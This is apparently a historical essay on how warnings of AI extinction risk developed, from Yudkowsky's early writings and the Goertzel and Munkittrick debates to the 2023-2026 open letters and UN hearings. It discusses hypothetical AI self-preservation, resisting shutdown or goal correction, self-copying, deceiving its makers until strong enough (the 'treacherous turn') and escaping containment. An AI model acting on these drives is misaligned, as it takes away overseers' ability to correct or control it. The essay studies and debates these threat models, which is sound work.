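Yudkowsky described the change in a series of essays in 2008. He wrote them about six years afterwards and meant them as lessons, so they show how he came to understand his mistake but may be less reliable about what he thought at the time. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky 2008) he recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to writers who thought the Earth was running out of resources. He also came to believe that intelligence was closely tied to morality, because nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. It seemed to follow that a superintelligence would be supremely moral, so nobody would have to give it good values and the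 main mistake would be to build it too slowly.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had noticed the problem of how to build a machine whose goals are good for people, which he called Friendly AI, but he kept going. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008), he stopped in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realised what it would really have done. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (ed. Yudkowsky and Ruby), an index to the essays, dates the final change to 2003.

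He had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he believed that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Even after he accepted that Friendly AI mattered, he constructed careful arguments for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake and continuing at full speed. He thought his error was that he had never really believed failure could happen. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. He had not grasped that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his reasons were.

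He concluded that even the best project in the field could kill everyone. He also stopped accepting ignorance as an excuse. When he told people how small a target they had to hit, they asked how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He wrote that in his own earlier state of ignorance, he could have saved himself only by refusing to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. This is a strict form of the precautionary principle, which he adopted little more than a year before the Extropians held their conference against it. He remained a transhumanist. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a message from December 2002 in which he hoped that somebody would put at least a hundred million dollars a year into research on raising human intelligence.

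Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful team would not be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI faster unless the plan led to a good outcome.

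Either Yudkowsky or Legg could be right, depending on the probabilities. Suppose that a careful team has a 50% chance of making a safe machine if it builds one now and a 90% chance if it waits five years, and that careless rivals have a 10% chance. If *q* is the probability that the rivals finish during those five years, the chance of a safe machine if the team waits is 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, or 0.9 − 0.8*q*. Waiting is therefore better if *q* is below one half. Yudkowsky's rule of never proceeding without knowledge leaves out *q*, while Legg's objection leaves out how much the team would gain by waiting.

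### The four premises

The argument that Yudkowsky and others developed over the following decade has four premises. One is that a machine's intelligence and its goals vary independently. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever it is, so an extremely intelligent machine could have no goal except calculating more digits of pi. Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It contradicts Yudkowsky's youthful belief that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Defenders of the thesis usually accept that a superintelligence might understand why killing is wrong, but say it might not care, as a historian can understand a religion without obeying it. The premise removes one reason to expect safety, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely, since engineers don't choose a mind at random.

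In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for another premise, that almost any goal makes it useful to stay in existence and acquire resources. His example was a chess-playing robot, which can't win games if it is switched off and wins more of them with more computing power. He argued that unless its makers design it very carefully, it will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take what it needs regardless of anyone's safety. It will also protect its goals. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and could foresee that they would if he took it. A machine with the wrong goal would have the same kind of reason to prevent its makers from correcting that goal.

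Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. A machine that is indifferent to people therefore has reason to harm them if they might switch it off or are using matter and energy that it could use. But until it is strong enough to overpower them, it would do better to get the resources it needs by trading with people or obeying them.

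The argument also holds that human values are complex and hard to specify, so engineers may be unable to tell a machine what they want even though they choose its goals. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine with nearly all of our values but not our dislike of boredom. It might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated endlessly. He called value "fragile" because he thought losing even one such component could destroy most of what makes the future worth having.

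Human values could be complex without being fragile, and programmers' chance of getting them right depends heavily on how fragile they are. Suppose human values have twenty components, and programmers have an independent 95% chance of getting each one right. If one mistake ruins everything, their chance of success is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If the result is still tolerable with up to three mistakes, their chance rises to about 98%, even though the values are just as complex.

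The last premise is that a machine may improve itself too fast for anyone to correct it. Good had described the process in 1965, and by the 2000s people called the sudden version a "hard take-off" or "foom". Engineers normally get complicated things wrong at first and then fix them. If a machine goes from roughly human ability to vast superiority in days or weeks, they may get only one attempt. Robin Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to spread through many firms and machines, with none getting far ahead of the rest of the world.

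The claim these premises support depends on how many of them a person accepts.

| Someone who accepts that… | can conclude that… |
|---|---|
| intelligence and goals vary independently | extinction is possible, because a superintelligence could be indifferent to people |
| and most goals make resources and self-preservation useful | extinction is possible, and an indifferent machine would have reasons to cause it |
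| and human values are hard to specify | makers will probably get the goals wrong, so people are safe only if they can correct the machine in time |
| and self-improvement is too fast to correct | extinction is the default, unless the makers solve the problem beforehand |
| and nobody can solve the problem beforehand | extinction is certain if anyone builds the machine |

The final row adds a fifth premise that Yudkowsky did not hold in these years, since his institute existed to solve the problem beforehand. He came much closer to holding it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The default claim requires a hard take-off or something else that prevents correction. For example, a slowly improving machine could deceive its makers until it was too strong to correct, or people could depend on their machines so much that they could not safely switch them off,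 as in the passage that had frightened Joy.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The best-known reply from inside the movement came from Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who was building an AGI system called OpenCog and chaired Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, when Goertzel held the title of Director of Research there, and he was still one of its advisers. In autumn 2010 the institute's supporters filled the comments on his blog with pleas for his project to fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

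In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. He agreed that AGI was an existential risk and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he denied that this was the default outcome. He hoped to become "a transhuman superbeing", but wanted the ordinary human race to continue for anyone who preferred it. He named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil among those who knew the institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea either.

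Goertzel also complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but had never seen a clear logical argument for it. He therefore constructed one from four premises: a random mind would have only a small chance of being friendly, human values are fragile, a hard take-off could happen, and a hard take-off without provable friendliness would probably end badly. He found the first plausible but unproven, because a highly intelligent mind might feel connected to the universe in a way that discouraged it from "squashing other sentiences". He was more doubtful about the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they had changed for thousands of years and already came in many forms. He considered a hard take-off possible, but very unlikely before some machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress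 to that level to be somewhat gradual.

In his reconstruction, an unproven AGI will "probably" have a hard take-off, which will "probably" produce a machine that does not keep people around. Both steps can be probable without the outcome being probable. If each has a 70% chance, the chance of both is 49%. But this counts only one route to disaster. If a slow take-off also carried a 10% risk, the total would be 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%. The institute's supporters could have strengthened the argument by adding other routes, but they would have had to defend each one.

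Yudkowsky's readers discussed the essay on the forum LessWrong. One replied that Goertzel had misunderstood fragility. The danger was mainly that installing roughly human values at all is harder than most AGI programmers think, rather than that the values would drift once installed. Changes in human values over the centuries do little to answer this objection, since people inherited the same brains throughout. Another reader noted that Goertzel elsewhere called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, and asked whether Goertzel was nearly certain that his own design would set off a good one, or accepted a significant risk and couldn't see why that might alarm people.

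Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was largely fair. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had both published parts of it in 2008, but nobody had written a short statement with its premises in order. The LessWrong post that shared his essay, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), was soon followed by another called *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). In spring 2012 a forum member was still asking for "the best compact formalization" of the argument from fast take-off. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the argument at book length in 2014.

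Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about software holds in the physical world only if our physics is right, and physicists revise it from time to time. The proof would also need a mathematical definition of safety, and nobody knew how to write one that captured the everyday idea. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might provably keep to its goal, but it would need far more computing power than anyone could supply. He expected any practical AGI to be somewhat unpredictable. If he was right, this alone was a reason for more worry, since the danger would remain and proof could not guard against it, but he treated it as a reason to look for a different remedy.

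He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and restrain dangerous technology. He knew the objection that one of these early systems might take off before anyone had learned enough. Another problem is that a machine too weak to gain anything by disobeying may behave the same whether or not it has good values, so studying it may not show what a stronger version would do.

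His argument about delay was close to More's proactionary principle. People were dying every day, he wrote, and AGI could cure diseases and help protect the world from other technologies. He answered the charge about the Holocaust by saying that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma". He added that "the race" would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he decided.

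The two sides still shared most of their transhumanism. In January 2012 the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) by listing what he and Goertzel agreed on. The list began with the claims that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology can avoid it, and that humans can be enhanced by merging with technology. The two men disagreed over how likely it was that the next step towards these aims would kill everyone.

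### Anissimov and Munkittrick

Danaylov (2010), in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, introduces Anissimov as the Singularity Institute's media director and a fundraiser for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks. In January 2011 Anissimov published a blog post called "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity". Kyle Munkittrick, a programme director at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, answered it in *Discover* magazine.

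In *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, Munkittrick (2011) quotes Anissimov at length. Anissimov argued that common-sense morality is more complicated than it looks, and that combining this complexity with great power creates an immense problem. He argued that an advanced AI could copy itself onto any available computer, work day and night, improve its own design and invent machines that reproduce. He also thought people overestimate how robust they are, since they would die if a machine altered the atmosphere for its own purposes or if the surface temperature changed by more than a few dozen degrees. He wrote that our preferences "are not a magical mist" that can persuade any type of mind to respect us.

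His title ranks the Singularity above other threats but doesn't indicate how probable the disaster is. The Lifeboat Foundation's page on Anissimov quotes him as saying that existential risk deserves attention even if we think its probability "extremely low", because it would kill everyone and end all the transhumanist hopes. On these grounds, a person can call something humanity's biggest threat while believing only that extinction is possible, though most readers would take the title as a stronger claim.

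Munkittrick had once believed in something like the *Terminator* films, but he noticed that his doubts returned whenever Anissimov described an AGI doing something, such as removing the atmosphere. He asked how it would do that. Skynet, the computer in the films, could attack because the military had connected it to nuclear weapons and given it armed robots. He thought an AGI that started on a closed network would stay there, and he called it preposterous to suppose that it could trick the very smart scientists who had helped program it. Even if it got out, he argued, it would need "helping hands", and if it launched every nuclear missile, it would destroy the infrastructure it ran on.

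The think tank also published Munkittrick's essay on its own site, where readers disputed it. One replied that an AI on the internet could earn money and pay people to do what it wanted. A second doubted that anyone would try to contain an AGI, since its owners would want applications and results. A third cited the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs with no contact with the physical world helped drive share prices down sharply within minutes, and asked what would happen to cities if a machine disrupted food deliveries.

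Munkittrick answered that harm of this kind would be traumatic but would not wipe out humanity. He argued that an AGI would lack raw materials, machines it could operate without people, and its own power supply. People mined the ore and maintained the power stations, and cars could not drive or refuel themselves. He called a hard take-off "practically impossible" for these reasons. He conceded that a fully automated world of networked robots would pose a different kind of threat, but he thought such a world was a long way off.

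He gave up much of his case with this concession, because the threat now depended on how far automation had gone. Some of his examples are out of date, since driverless cars now carry passengers in several cities. One reader pointed out that Anissimov had made no claim about speed, and that it didn't matter whether an AGI took days or years to become powerful if its goals conflicted with ours. That is true of the final outcome, but years would give people more time to notice and correct a mistake. Omohundro's premise also supports both sides here, because a machine that wants to survive and depends on human miners and engineers has a strong reason to keep them alive until it can replace them.

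The most useful objection came from a reader who thought both men had neglected the machine's motives. He wrote that an AI's makers choose its motivation when they design it, and that Anissimov had assumed simple and dangerous motives without describing any mechanism that would produce them. Anissimov had answered this in his post by saying that somebody would have to do the hard work of programming in moral complexity. But hard work can still be likely to succeed, and the passages quoted from his post contain no estimate of the chance of failure.

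### Three objections to the framing

Some critics objected less to the premises than to how people presented the conclusion. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular LessWrong contributor, shared the institute's concern about superintelligence. In *Against "AI risk"* (2012), he asked why the institute and the forum concentrated so heavily on a sudden take-off and showed much less concern for engineered viruses, nanotechnology, destructive wars, or a future in which copied human minds multiply until they can only just support themselves. He warned that they sometimes gave the impression of "being a doomsday cult", and that it would help to dwell less on one scenario. He wondered whether any cult had ever said that doom was probable without being sure how it would come.

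The longest reply, apparently by the researcher Carl Shulman, was that most items on the list were forms of AI risk, since copied minds running on computers are AIs by the standard definitions. The others, he wrote, were smaller existential risks or already received far more attention. He thought an engineered plague was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than to kill everyone, and experts on nuclear winter had told him that a global nuclear war was very unlikely to end humanity. For AI, he thought the chances of a catastrophe and of an existential disaster were close. If he was right, the phrase "extinction-level" suits AI better than plague or nuclear war, where most of the danger lies in disasters that leave survivors.

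Dai answered that most people who heard "AI risk" would still think of a new machine rapidly destroying civilisation. He asked whether a newcomer to the institute's public writings would conclude that it cared about a narrow range of scenarios, and was told "Yes". He also objected that the phrase could reassure people too much. It reminded them of accidents in physics, so AI researchers could think their work was fine as long as it had little chance of immediately destroying the Earth. He thought the real problem was how to build or become a superintelligence that shares our values, and that any advance that brought the deadline closer without helping to solve this problem was harmful, even if the advance itself was perfectly safe. Neither he nor his critics found a better name. One suggestion was "future-tech threats and opportunities", and the person who wrote the long reply thought that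 "Singularity" would bring a sudden take-off to mind even more than "AI" did.

James Hughes, a sociologist and a director of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Cirkovic edited and to which Yudkowsky also contributed. Hughes defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one. He found it in many cultures, in both religious and secular movements. Premillennialists expect things to become dreadful before the perfect world arrives. They generally believe that people cannot influence the outcome and can only save as many souls as possible beforehand. Post-millennialists believe that specific human achievements are needed to bring about the better world. According to the chapter's abstract, hopes and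 fears about technology follow the same patterns, and lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks or to become fatalistic about them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in CDAMM, a dictionary of apocalyptic movements, sorts beliefs about AI in a similar way. It suggests that the hope for a golden age made by humans could be a form of postmillennialism, and treats the fear of eradication as apocalyptic thinking. The claim that extinction is certain resembles premillennial fatalism, without the paradise afterwards, but calling extinction the default implies that what people do beforehand will decide the outcome, and in that respect it is closer to postmillennialism.

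The resemblance does not settle whether the claim is true, because an astronomer who found an asteroid on course for the Earth would also sound rather like the many prophets who have announced the end of the world. Hughes did not use the comparison to dismiss the risks. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, summarised the chapter when it came out. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, Cannon (2008) reports that Hughes saw motivational value in millennial traditions, provided that people avoid utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, passivity, and the belief that salvation belongs to a chosen few. The last warning was awkward for a small institute because its members thought they understood the danger better than almost anyone else.

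Later research supports the concern about fatalism. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a psychological study of how beliefs about the end of the world affect responses to threats such as climate change and AI. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* adds that people who believed divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventive measures.

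The least friendly criticism came from a blogger at *The New Atlantis*, an American journal of technology and society whose bloggers opposed transhumanism. The blogger named Anissimov, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil among writers who "function as a sort of disinformation campaign on behalf of transhumanists". The blogger argued that their warnings let any transhumanist answer a charge of recklessness by saying that serious people were already thinking about the dangers, and then go back to looking forward to the technology with a clear conscience. As evidence, the blogger said that the warnings had not reduced enthusiasm. Anissimov, for instance, had applauded the idea of deliberately warming the planet, then soon deleted his post because of the possibility of catastrophic methane release.

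Anissimov had argued that transhumanism alone "calls attention to the riskiest technologies whose failure could even mean our extinction". The blogger replied that only transhumanists advocated those technologies so gleefully in the first place. A reader asked whether the alternative was not to discuss the ethics at all, and thought that imperfect rules were better than none. Anissimov later credited the blog with prompting him to reconsider, and The New Atlantis noted with satisfaction that he had conceded that some criticisms of transhumanism were valid.

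The charge fits a contributor to the website Singularity Hub, discussed by The New Atlantis, who did not believe that anyone could control an advanced AI but was optimistic anyway because he thought people would be "wise enough to walk away" from Armageddon. It fits Yudkowsky badly. He had given up his own plan to build an AGI as soon as possible, and according to Goertzel, his institute was doing no practical AGI work. The institute's supporters also told Goertzel, a fellow transhumanist, that they hoped his project would fail, which people running a public relations campaign for the technology would be unlikely to do. But they did not stop Goertzel, who continued to work on OpenCog.

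The New Atlantis's blogger wrote that anyone who understood the basics of AI and software verification would laugh at the idea of highly complex software with guaranteed behaviour, particularly behaviour as sophisticated as being "friendly". Goertzel also rejected the idea, and concluded that researchers should build early systems and learn from them. The blogger concluded that people should choose not to build superintelligence at all, and quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". Yudkowsky thought that nobody could guarantee such behaviour yet, and wanted people to wait until somebody could.

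## 2013 to 2026: how the warning was worded for the public

In January 2013 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The immediate reason was that Singularity University, a training company Kurzweil had co-founded, had just bought the institute's annual conference, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. The change also looks like an attempt to escape the institute's transhumanist past, and image did affect the choice of the new name. Researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", and MIRI (2013) called the new name's vagueness "a feature, not a bug". In the announcement, MIRI described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society".

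A reader commenting under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, on LessWrong, was glad that the institute had dropped "Singularity" from its name, because the word gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". On its new website, the renamed Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a shift away from "movement-building". According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the staff put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics. They also got on better with academic AI researchers and with effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. For the next ten years, other people wrote most of the warnings that reached the public.

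### Names for the work

People also kept renaming the subject. Yudkowsky had called it Friendly AI, after the kind of machine he wanted, but to a newcomer "friendly" suggests politeness. "AI safety" sounded like a branch of engineering, and a researcher could work on it without believing that AI would kill anyone. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase.

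"Alignment", a more exact term, means getting a machine's goals to match what its makers intend or what people value. It became common after the computer scientist Stuart Russell began using the term "value alignment" in about 2014. According to a history of MIRI on the Longterm Wiki, MIRI's researchers began working on the problem more than a decade before anyone coined the term.

The terms "safety" and "alignment" grew broader as companies adopted them. By 2022 they could mean stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, so Yudkowsky and others on Twitter started to write "AI notkilleveryoneism" for work on preventing AI from killing everyone. The new term was too specific to be broadened in the same way, but it was probably too informal for ministers to use in speeches. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress crime and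 national security.

### *Superintelligence* and the two tones of 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, brought the argument to readers outside transhumanist mailing lists. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligent machine might get far enough ahead of every rival to shape the future according to its goals. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis and Omohundro's point about resources, and concluded that humanity could easily go extinct soon afterwards. He titled the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" and devoted much of the rest of the book to preventing that outcome, either by limiting what the machine can do or by giving it suitable goals.

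Bostrom also used the term "treacherous turn" for the weakness in Goertzel's plan to test weak machines first. A machine with bad goals may behave well until it is strong enough to win, then stop. This doesn't apply to machines too simple to detect a test, but their makers may not notice when the machines become able to.

Bostrom discussed copying brains into computers and selecting embryos for intelligence as possible routes to superintelligence. He ended by hoping that humanity would use the resources of the cosmos with compassion and joy. But a reader could accept his whole argument without knowing that he had co-founded a transhumanist association.

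In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and would co-found OpenAI that December, praised the book. Altman (2015) wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Like Anissimov's title four years earlier, the phrase ranks the threat without giving its probability. Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but unlikely to kill everyone. He added that a machine could kill us without hating us, as we kill bacteria when we wash our hands. He remarked that if humans disappeared because they were no longer the fittest species, this would in some sense be "the system working as designed", but that as a human he felt we should fight it.

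The Future of Life Institute, a group set up in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, had taken a much milder tone in January 2015. Its open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and mentioned "pitfalls" but not extinction. Thousands signed it, including Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026), and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who has long dismissed fears of a machine takeover. By signing, both men agreed only that more research would be useful.

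### From "replace us" to extinction in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four months later the same institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Its main text does not use the word "extinction", though readers could easily infer that risk. Because the letter raised the danger through questions, signing it did not commit anyone to a probability.

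Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the problem. In *Time* that March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the obvious outcome was that literally everyone on Earth would die. He allowed that people could survive building one after a great deal of preparation, so this was a very strong form of the default claim. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. The next day, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction, and people in the briefing room laughed.

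Two months later, many leading researchers and executives signed a statement that also used the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement treats extinction as possible without estimating its probability, so specialists who disagree widely about the probability could all sign it. It doesn't specify what anyone should do beyond giving the risk priority. Pollsters soon tested how the public responded to the statement.

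### Broader coalitions and softer words

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Its statement lists its concerns, starting with people becoming economically obsolete and ending with possible extinction, which it introduces with the word "even". Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a month earlier. The institute's signatories included Nobel laureates, retired military officers and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, who probably would not all have signed a statement worded as starkly as that title.

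*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is about "keeping humans in charge". Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as groups such as Pause AI. The Future of Life Institute now has the slogan "Fighting for a human future". In 1998 a subscriber to the transhumanists' mailing list wanted to transcend every boundary that defines "human", an aim that the name "pro-human" would not have suited.

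In January 2026, Amodei, by then chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he thought false and self-fulfilling, and any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) nevertheless described the essay as a warning of "civilization-level damage". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving tree Treebeard.

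Employees of the leading AI laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the text with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers began with hope for "a dramatically better future", then warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet, although Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described their aim as an "AI slowdown plan". In an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

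Soares, the president of MIRI, went through the statement clause by clause. He noted that experts disagreed over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. The engineers would look bad if they opened a joint statement by saying that the bridge could lead to much better commutes. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of a test and hack companies, while many of those signing meant machines that might replace humanity. He also saw little use in "security measures" against machines that had already begun to improve themselves.

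The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording was soft and ambiguous, but defended it. He argued that people with very different beliefs could sign because the letter called for "pacing" instead of a pause and left out the full scale of the threat, and that more explicit wording would have drawn fewer signatures. He would have preferred the letter to be plainer about existential risk, but thought its request was right whatever one believed about extinction.

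### September to November 2026

The word "extinction" was soon back in the headlines. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano's wording is broader than the headline's, because loss of control could lead to extinction, but people might also survive under machines they could no longer overrule.

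On 12 September, Amodei (2026) began *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. More and Goertzel had long used such deaths as an argument against delay, but Amodei argued for slowing down. He listed loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption as the main risks. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) could take over the whole internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Humanity could recover from such a disaster, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing if more powerful systems lacked safeguards.

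Pacing, as Amodei defined it, means that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. It does not mean halting training. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he wanted done with the time, including better testing and more work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Altman agreed the same weekend and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, in a post reproduced in Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026).

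Eleven days later both men spoke at the UN Security Council. Amodei said that "if managed poorly" AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that they also praised the technology's benefits. Bengio, who did not run an AI company, rejected the argument that competition left the companies no choice. He told the council that "the race is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He also wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

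In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would include "speed limits" on machines improving themselves. He still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He also objected to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because builders and governments can raise or lower that chance. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction is certain, but a weaker objection to estimating the risk, because a forecaster can include a guess about how people will behave.

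In the same month, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and said that a good future probably requires the industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman had said in a newspaper interview that control could pass to AI by accident or design, and that he and his colleague Greg Brockman thought handing it over would be a "terrible idea".

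The two men then published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if nobody could understand it. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In an accompanying post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman explained that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". He didn't say how people would become more capable, though transhumanists have proposed many ways. In 2015 he had warned that machines might end humanity, but his main concern was now that people would stop being in charge.

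### What governments took up and what they refused

Governments reacted quickly in 2023. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI that year. In September, as Bareis and colleagues note, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. In November, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not using the word "extinction". Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models.

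The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a milder transparency law a year later. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that attention to the worst imaginable outcome hinders regulation of present harms, such as discriminatory policing and the power of large technology companies.

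In 2026 the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the heads of the laboratories "are right". He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency the following year. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer international cooperation, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure. The day before, Donald Trump had rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. His government did agree with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and it drew up a voluntary accord with American companies on safety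 controls. These measures gave the employees who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" a small part of what they had asked for, but nobody got a pause, a ban or a licensing system.

### Why the warning spread

If the warning spread because it stopped sounding transhumanist, transhumanist hopes should have faded from the texts as the audience grew.

| Text | Danger | Hopes beside it |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Extinction could easily follow | Humanity using the resources of the cosmos well |
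| "Robust and beneficial" letter, January 2015 | "Pitfalls" | An end to disease and poverty |
| Altman, February 2015 | A threat to every human life | None |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Replacement; loss of control | A "flourishing future" with AI |
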